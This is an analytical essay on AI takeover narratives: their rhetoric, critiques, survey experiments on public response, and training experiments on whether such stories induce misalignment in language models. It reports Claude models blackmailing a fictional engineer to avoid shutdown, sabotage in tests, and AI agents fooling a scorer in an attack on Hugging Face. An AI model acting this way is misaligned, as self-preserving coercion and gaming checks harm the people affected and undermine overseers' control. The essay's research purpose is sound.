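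The form of a warning counts against it only if false warnings take that form more often than true ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 80 percent of false warnings of catastrophe use apocalyptic language, and so do 60 percent of true ones. If you gave a warning a 10 percent chance of being true before you noticed its language, you should now give it

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.077,

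or just under 8 percent. You should become a little more sceptical, but you still need to look at the argument.

Nuclear war shows that a warning can be apocalyptic and still be true. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, later said that its test had reminded him of a line in Hindu scripture about death, the destroyer of worlds. In 1970 the American evangelical Hal Lindsey published *The Late Great Planet Earth*, which interpreted biblical prophecy as predicting nuclear war and suggested that the end would come within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948. It sold millions of copies. The end didn't come, but that was no reason to dismiss the danger of nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union had come close to war over Cuba in 1962, and in 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported an American attack that the officer on duty correctly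 judged to be a false alarm.

The nuclear example shows that a prediction can have a religious form and still be true, but it doesn't make an AI takeover more likely. People knew from physics and from Hiroshima that nuclear weapons were dangerous, and AI has had no comparable disaster. The evidence today is more like that of 1939, when physicists who warned governments about a possible bomb had a mechanism and some laboratory results but no explosion. Many dangers predicted at that stage have never materialized.

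Nuclear war also shows that apocalyptic language can describe a real danger but exaggerate its size. People often called it the end of the world, but the RAND team that studied extinction thought some people would most likely survive even if every warhead went off. Hundreds of millions of deaths would still be a catastrophe, but a government that expects survivors has reason to store food for them.

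### What 81 academic papers left out

A better way to test these warnings is to examine their premises. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) tried this with the academic literature on existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of scholarly journals, and found 233 entries, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the papers themselves. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

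They found several assumptions that many of the papers relied on without much support:

- A considerable share brought in consciousness, sentience or self-awareness when describing AI out of control, and tended to take it for granted that machines would acquire them.
- Papers often moved from today's AI to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, without defining it clearly or explaining how one would lead to the other.
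- Many gave probabilities or dates for events that nobody knows how to model. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers lend their authors an air of precision and objectivity.
- Almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics. Thorstad was an exception, because he asked whether physical limits on chips would slow the growth of machine intelligence.

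The complaint about numbers is fair, and it applies to the percentages that newspapers repeated in autumn 2026, including Christiano's. The last complaint is the most serious for takeover stories, because a story that ignores power stations and chip plants leaves out the AI's upkeep and probably much of its means of taking over.

The finding about consciousness counts against authors who make sentience the turning point, but not against Bostrom. The dispute with Searle showed that Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on sentience.

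Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that non-academic publications such as blogs and books dominate this debate, but they left these out of their sample because they expected peer review to guarantee better arguments. As a result, they missed some of the writers who take material limits most seriously. Cotra's account of self-sufficient AI is a newsletter post, and *AI 2027* came out on the web after their search. They also describe most of their findings with words like "many" and "almost no", so readers can't tell how common each fault is.

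Bareis and colleagues end by calling these futures "wishful worries", a phrase they borrow for problems we would be glad to have instead of our actual ones, and they doubt that policymakers should give them priority. These conclusions go further than their evidence. They show that many papers argue badly for existential risk, which is a reason to stop relying on those papers, but the risk may still be real, and someone else may have argued for it better.

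### The charge of an older ideology

Other critics object to the politics they see behind these futures. In a 2024 article in First Monday, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly speaking, all seven use reason or technology to pursue a much better or much larger human future. Gebru and Torres trace them back to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. They argue that the same ideals drive the race to build general AI, and that the systems built in its name harm groups that already have little power. They count both those who promise paradise and those who warn of extinction as part of TESCREAL. Ali (2019) had earlier connected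 Geraci's Apocalyptic AI with race and whiteness.

The charge has some historical basis. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society. Several people from the movements have answered it. In 2023 the sociologist James Hughes, a transhumanist, and his co-author Eli Sennesh compared the TESCREAL thesis to a conspiracy theory and said it ignored a long left-wing tradition of placing hope in technology. The writer Ozy Brennan, an effective altruist, objected in Asterisk that the acronym lumps together people who disagree about many things.

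The replies are right that a shared ancestor doesn't give people shared beliefs. Even if it did, tracing an argument to a disreputable source wouldn't refute it. But Gebru and Torres have a stronger point about values. Whether a future counts as salvation or catastrophe depends on what you want, as Moravec's cheerful account of humanity's replacement illustrates. People who find that future attractive and have the money to work towards it are making a choice on behalf of everyone else.

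Longtermism raises a similar question about whose interests count. Most longtermists would say that future people matter too and that there could be enormously many of them. Bareis and colleagues describe the view more strongly, as the claim that all possible future people are worth more than those alive now. A longtermist may spend money on a small chance of preventing extinction when others would spend it on fighting malaria. But people can oppose a takeover that might kill eight billion living people without being longtermists.

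### Three stories and who can still act

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare existential-risk warnings with two rival stories. They chose one manifesto for each of three groups: people who warn of extinction; "accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible; and critical scholars, who concentrate on the harm AI does now. For each manifesto, they asked what future it describes, what social order and values its authors support, what role they give science and technology, and how much people can still do to change the outcome.

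| Text | The future if nothing changes | Who can act, and how |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | Superintelligence disempowers humanity or wipes it out | Governments, by quickly agreeing on a worldwide "off switch" for AI development |
| Marc Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | Markets and technology bring abundance, unless regulators get in the way | Entrepreneurs and engineers, by building |
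| DAIR, *Research Philosophy* (2022) | AI deepens existing inequality | The communities it affects, by reshaping a system or refusing to have it |

Gebru founded the research institute DAIR, so she is criticizing the other two stories from within one of the three camps. The comparison also reveals a mistake in the review by Bareis and colleagues. They say Andreessen's political ties have helped bring existential risk into American policy, but Oldenburg and Papyshev show him dismissing such worries as an obstacle to progress.

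They conclude that all three stories are deterministic, because each makes the future look fixed unless people adopt its remedy. This seems too strong, since a doctor who says an infection will kill you unless you take antibiotics isn't denying you a choice. But they are right that each story leaves room for very few remedies, and for few people besides those its authors already trust. A reader of MIRI's text could reasonably conclude that a law short of a worldwide halt isn't worth having.

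One manifesto can't represent everyone in a camp, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know how such stories reach policymakers. Bengio thinks extinction is possible and also leads an international report that covers many smaller dangers, so the categories are less separate in practice than in theory.

Oldenburg and Papyshev would rather governments tried out rules on a small scale, recorded the harm AI actually does, and gave its victims ways to complain and get compensation. One objection is that nobody can learn from a takeover after it has happened. They answer that worst-case scenarios are still useful as hypotheses to test, and they point to American nuclear regulators, who revised their rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island while also estimating the risk of worse ones. They concede that there might be no second chance after losing a war with a superintelligence. Their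 approach therefore depends on smaller failures coming first. Investigators did learn from one such failure, the attack on Hugging Face, but a capable system might not cause another before it took over.

### Urgency, meaning and what people overlook

Presenting AI as a coming apocalypse gives everybody a reason to act now. It also gives meaning to ordinary work, because an engineer who spends her week looking for bugs in a test can believe she is helping to decide the fate of the species. These attractions help explain why people join such a cause and stay in it, and why companies might find the framing useful. But we would also want people to feel urgency if the danger were real.

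People who fear the end of the world can still take modest measures. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders and agreed with Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The line made a misunderstanding less likely, and the treaty reduced the fallout that people were already breathing and drinking, though neither step could prevent a nuclear war by itself.

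An all-or-nothing story can make steps like these look pointless. Suppose an inspection law would cut the chance of a takeover that kills everyone from 10 percent to 9. Someone who asks only whether the law would save humanity will conclude that it probably wouldn't. But one percent of eight billion is 80 million, so on these assumptions the law would save 80 million lives in expectation, and even a convinced believer in the danger should want it unless it gets in the way of something better.

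The framing can also make people overlook harms that fall short of the end of the world. Thelot lists facial recognition that misidentifies black and brown people, police software that sends more officers to the same neighbourhoods, and hiring programs that reject disabled applicants. These harms affect some people far more than others, so they don't fit easily into a story about the fate of the whole species. Critics often assert that talk of extinction draws attention away from such problems, and experiments can test that claim.

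Even some kinds of takeover are easy to overlook in this way. In Bales's example, people keep the Earth and live well while machines decide the future of the rest of the galaxy. In the gradual version, elections continue but decide less and less. Nobody dies in either story, and there is no day on which the world ends, so people waiting for an apocalypse might not object until it was too late to change anything.

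## Experiments on what takeover stories do to readers and to AI models

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, argue that talk of extinction distracts regulators from the harm AI already does. Their examples are wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They accuse AI companies of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers, made a similar complaint. Before ChatGPT became famous, the 2022 interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already mentioned that superintelligence stories may distract people from more pressing issues.

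The charge that takeover stories distract from present harms assumes that attention is limited, so attention to one danger must come at the expense of another. The public might worry less about present harms after hearing about extinction, or institutions might spend their time and money on the wrong problem. Only the effect on the public is easy to test with an experiment.

### Five headlines and a questionnaire

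Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people for their 2025 paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody could take part twice.

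Each experiment had four main groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the style would be the same across topics.

People then rated several possible results of AI, such as biased decisions, job losses or catastrophe. In the first study they rated whether AI could cause each one. In the second they rated how likely it was within ten years and how large its impact would be, and in the third they rated all three. The extinction headlines had these effects:

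| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
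| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

*P* measures how easily chance alone could produce a result, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect on anything, 69 tests at that threshold would produce three or four false positives on average, so the *P* values in the table include a correction for the number of tests.

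The headlines made AI seem more capable of ending humanity, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms mostly rose a little or stayed the same. The exception was a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which Hanna and Bender would have predicted, but it narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't recur in the larger third study. The third study's published figures imply a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small loss of concern is still possible. The paper's title therefore states the finding a little more firmly than the results support. Hoes and Gilardi describe the results more cautiously as no *consistent* evidence of distraction.

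Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if taken literally, because existential harms could end humanity. The ratings may be close because a scale that stops at ten leaves too little room between losing a job and human extinction.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". It adds that Hoes had no obvious wish to defend people who warn of extinction, since she herself calls it "sci-fi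 doom". That is a fair reason to trust her result, but she studied survey respondents, while Hanna and Bender were writing about regulators.

### Why ratings can't settle it

Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on separate ratings of each harm, which let respondents worry more about all of them at once. A legislator with time for one hearing, an editor with one front page, or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. The first two studies also asked people to rank the harms and offered them a petition to sign, but the conclusion isn't based on those measures.

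The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines within minutes of people reading them. The control group had lived through 2023, when the extinction statement and the open letter calling for a moratorium were in the news for months. If that coverage had already distracted the public, it had distracted the control group too, and comparing the groups would not show the effect.

Testing the claim about institutions would require counting hearings, grants and news stories before and after the warnings. The evidence from late 2023 is mixed. President Biden's order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous models. Two days later, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work largely about AI's present effects on society. But at the British government's AI summit that week, most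 of the sessions on risk were about extreme dangers. We can't tell from this what officials and donors would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### Which warnings people find compelling

Extinction stories may not persuade anyone to act, even if they don't make people ignore other harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw each message about three times.

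Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk was the lowest-scoring theme "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers are also campaigners who want voters to demand regulation. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI, and their co-authors work for a campaign agency and a think tank. The researchers say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. Their result went against that message, so it's unlikely to be wishful thinking.

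Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with worries about jobs and children and using the public pressure to push for laws that also guard against catastrophe, such as independent audits and safety tests before release. This is close to the reverse of what Hanna and Bender fear, because here people who worry about extinction plan to talk about present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the strategy might not work, since politicians could satisfy the public with something shallow, such as an age limit for chatbots.

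Their focus groups give another reason for doubt. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the danger to them as political, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. So the most compelling theme could leave people anxious without getting them to sign anything.

The test compares messages only with one another, so one had to come last even if all 18 would have worked. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. A single line about an AI therapist making someone doubt what was real sharply lowered the average for mental health. An extinction message that was worded differently, or came from a speaker people trusted, might have done better.

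The fieldwork took place nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and eleven months before the insiders' warnings of September 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues think that extinction messages fail partly because people can't connect them to their own lives. They also suggest that people avoid reminders of death and underestimate exponential growth, but they concede that nobody has tested these explanations on AI. If the first explanation is right, news of a real attack could make the messages more effective.

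As of 2025, takeover stories seem to have had little influence on the general public, but they could still influence smaller groups. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* may encourage officials to race to develop AI, and a few hundred researchers who change careers, or a few donors, can matter a great deal without showing up in a survey of a thousand Americans.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

A much smaller group of readers might respond with violence. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) reports that before the attack the suspect told the makers of a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. He also had a manifesto with a list of AI executives to kill.

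Jordyn Abrams argues that apocalyptic language, much of it from the executives themselves, may be making such violence worse. People who think the end is near may take greater risks and feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She compares them with the Islamic State, which used a vision of the last days to justify its brutality, and with white supremacists who commit attacks hoping to hasten the collapse of society.

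If her account of the manifesto is right, fear of extinction was among the attacker's reasons. To blame the rhetoric, one would also have to show that the fear came from what executives and campaigners said, and that milder language would have prevented the attack. Someone already drawn to violence might have found another cause. Other attackers have acted without warnings of extinction to prompt them. Ted Kaczynski, whom Abrams also discusses, bombed people for nearly twenty years because he hated industrial society, and he stopped long before any AI company warned of extinction. In December 2024 a gunman killed the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in New York.

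Apocalyptic belief is also far too common to explain much violence by itself. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of American adults, about 100 million people, thought they were living in the end times. Almost none of the people who believe this attack anyone.

The rhetoric could still have caused the attack, just as a drug can kill one patient in a million. But doctors discover such side effects by comparing many people who took the drug with many who didn't, and a single attack doesn't allow that comparison. Abrams adds the case of the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. A second case adds little evidence if both were found by searching for violent people who feared AI.

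Researchers could get better evidence by counting threats and attacks against AI executives over several years, checking whether they increase after prominent public warnings, and comparing them with those against executives in other unpopular industries. They could also repeat Hoes and Gilardi's design and ask participants afterwards whether violence against AI companies is ever justified. Approval of violence is easier to measure than violence because it is much more common, although most people who approve of violence will never commit it.

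Abrams asks companies to be factual about the risks rather than hide them, and to avoid "doomerism". That is hard advice to follow for someone who sincerely thinks everyone may die, but such a person can still avoid suggesting that any means are justified. The usual argument for slowing AI down doesn't support an attack like this one, since hurting one executive doesn't change the race between companies.

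### Takeover stories as training data

Companies train language models on text that includes science fiction, AI safety research and scenarios such as *AI 2027*. A model playing an AI assistant draws on what this text suggests about how AIs behave. If most of the AIs in the text lie and scheme, the model may be more likely to do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Telling a takeover story would then make the events in it slightly more likely, whereas a story's effects usually have no bearing on whether it is true.

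Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by comparing models that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and was the product of some 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. There were four mixtures:

- **Unfiltered:** ordinary text, mostly from the web, with whatever it happened to contain about AI.
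- **Filtered:** the same kind of text without most discussion of AI or hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The filter caught about 9 percent of the web text.
- **Misalignment added:** the unfiltered text plus about 1 percent of invented documents in which an AI faces a choice and behaves badly.
- **Alignment added:** the unfiltered text plus about 1 percent of invented documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and behaves well.

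Other language models wrote the invented documents as research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction and film plots.

Tice and colleagues scored the models on 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions, one of them misaligned. The misaligned action always has some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. In one question, drawn from *AI 2027*, a model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers or to the model itself, which is the choice Agent-4 faces when it builds Agent-5. A model's score is the percentage of questions on which it picks the misaligned action, averaged over eight versions of the wording and answer order.

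The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks. Tice and colleagues created no documents for these, to see whether any effect carried over to them.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
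| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, cutting misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent. Misaligned choices also fell from 40 to 6 percent on the textbook questions, so the model hadn't merely memorised answers, though these questions have the same format as the others and concern similar dilemmas.

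Adding bad examples, the test that comes closest to the worry about takeover stories, had a much weaker effect. Misaligned choices rose from 45 to 51 percent on the questions that the documents covered and didn't rise on the others. Both figures are close to the 50 percent that a model would score by choosing at random.

Filtering helped more, but the filter removed ordinary discussion of AI as well as stories about AI villains, so we can't attribute the improvement to the absence of takeover stories. In many of the good examples, the AI considers the bad action before rejecting it, so their success doesn't mean that models should never encounter the idea of misbehaving.

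### What remained after later training

Before selling a model, developers follow this first stage with training on conversations and on judgements about which answers are better, partly to make the model safe. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same simple version of this further training. Afterwards, when both models were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model still made misaligned choices on 34 percent of the article questions, compared with 9 percent for the model with added alignment documents.

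The model with added *misalignment* documents also ended up scoring better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that if a model has already learned to represent bad behaviour clearly, later training may suppress that behaviour more easily. If so, a few more takeover stories in the training text could be useful, provided competent safety training follows.

The effects of later training can also wear off. The team reports in a forum post, also titled *Alignment Pretraining*, that further training on harmless material weakened these effects, and the models drifted back towards their earlier rates of misaligned choices. This is a reason to get base training right, but developers may not have to start from scratch. When good examples made up half of the text in only the final 1 percent of base training, models made misaligned choices 15 percent of the time after later training,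 compared with 13 percent when good examples were included throughout.

These percentages don't measure how often Claude or ChatGPT would scheme. The models tested were far behind the leading ones and couldn't carry out long tasks with software tools. They also only chose between two written options, which is different from acting. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced AI chip, so Tice and colleagues couldn't repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance. They also left out the reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that leading companies now use to improve a model's reasoning.

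### OpenAI's retest

OpenAI tried part of the experiment on a larger model in March 2026. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 documents about misbehaving AI, and the third on neither. It then trained all three in reasoning but left out safety training, which might have hidden a difference between them.

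On the original questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. The order did not hold on tests less similar to those questions. On seven tests of behaviour in chat, the versions with good and bad examples mostly scored about the same. The one with good examples did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one with bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. When the company tested the models as agents, for instance by giving them impossible programming tasks to see whether they would cheat, the three were indistinguishable on average.

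Both versions with extra documents did at least as well on every chat test as the version without them. OpenAI tentatively suggests that the documents made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the stories ended.

This is the best evidence so far against the view that writers endanger us by publishing takeover stories, but it is a preliminary result on one model. OpenAI used 340 million tokens of these documents and added them late in training. Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion in their main experiment, although 500 million were enough in their late-stage version. OpenAI's researchers say that more text, other kinds of documents or an earlier start might work better. They also didn't check whether the models behaved well because they detected that they were being tested.

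### Did science fiction teach Claude to blackmail?

Anthropic has reported more encouraging results with stories. In its 2025 tests, models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of trials. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the company's safety training was partly at fault, because it consisted mostly of chats and hardly covered situations in which Claude uses software tools. They suggest that in such situations Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in that story to do. They think these expectations most likely came from science fiction.

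Anthropic was less guarded on X, where it said it believed the original source of Claude's blackmail threats was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

In a related test about sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it had stepped out of the character that safety training had given it. When researchers trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution (the principles Anthropic wants it to follow), the rate of blackmail fell from 65 percent to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account, reports that such gains lasted through reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not found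 in its own model.

But good stories can reduce blackmail even if bad stories never caused it. To show that science fiction caused the blackmail, Anthropic would have to train a Claude model without science fiction and see whether the blackmail disappeared. The filtered model that Tice and colleagues trained comes closest to that test, but it is much smaller than any Claude model. We also can't attribute the whole fall from 65 to 19 percent to fiction, because the training text included documents about the constitution.

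Anthropic got better results with a method that used no stories. It trained a model on conversations in which the model gave thoughtful advice to people with ethical dilemmas, and misbehaviour on three tests, including one for blackmail, fell from 22 percent to almost zero. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail on the original test, but the company changed several parts of its training at once, so this doesn't show how much the stories contributed. Anthropic says its checks can't yet rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

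An AI company has an interest in tracing its product's bad behaviour to novelists and bloggers, though Anthropic also says that its own training failed to correct the problem. A reader on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, quotes a claim with the opposite emphasis, that pretraining is "a minority influence over the overall alignment of the model". People who publish detailed takeover scenarios online, as the group does, have an interest in that view.

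The attack on Hugging Face is easier to explain without stories, because training that rewards high scores can teach a model to fool a scorer even if it has never read a takeover story. Stories may matter more in scenarios that resemble fiction, such as the blackmail test.

If takeover stories do have some influence on models, developers can address it more easily than writers can, because developers choose the training text. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding examples of AIs behaving well worked better than removing discussion of AI. A company can generate millions of documents in which robots choose not to kill, while a novelist who stopped writing about murderous robots would barely change the amount of such writing on the internet.
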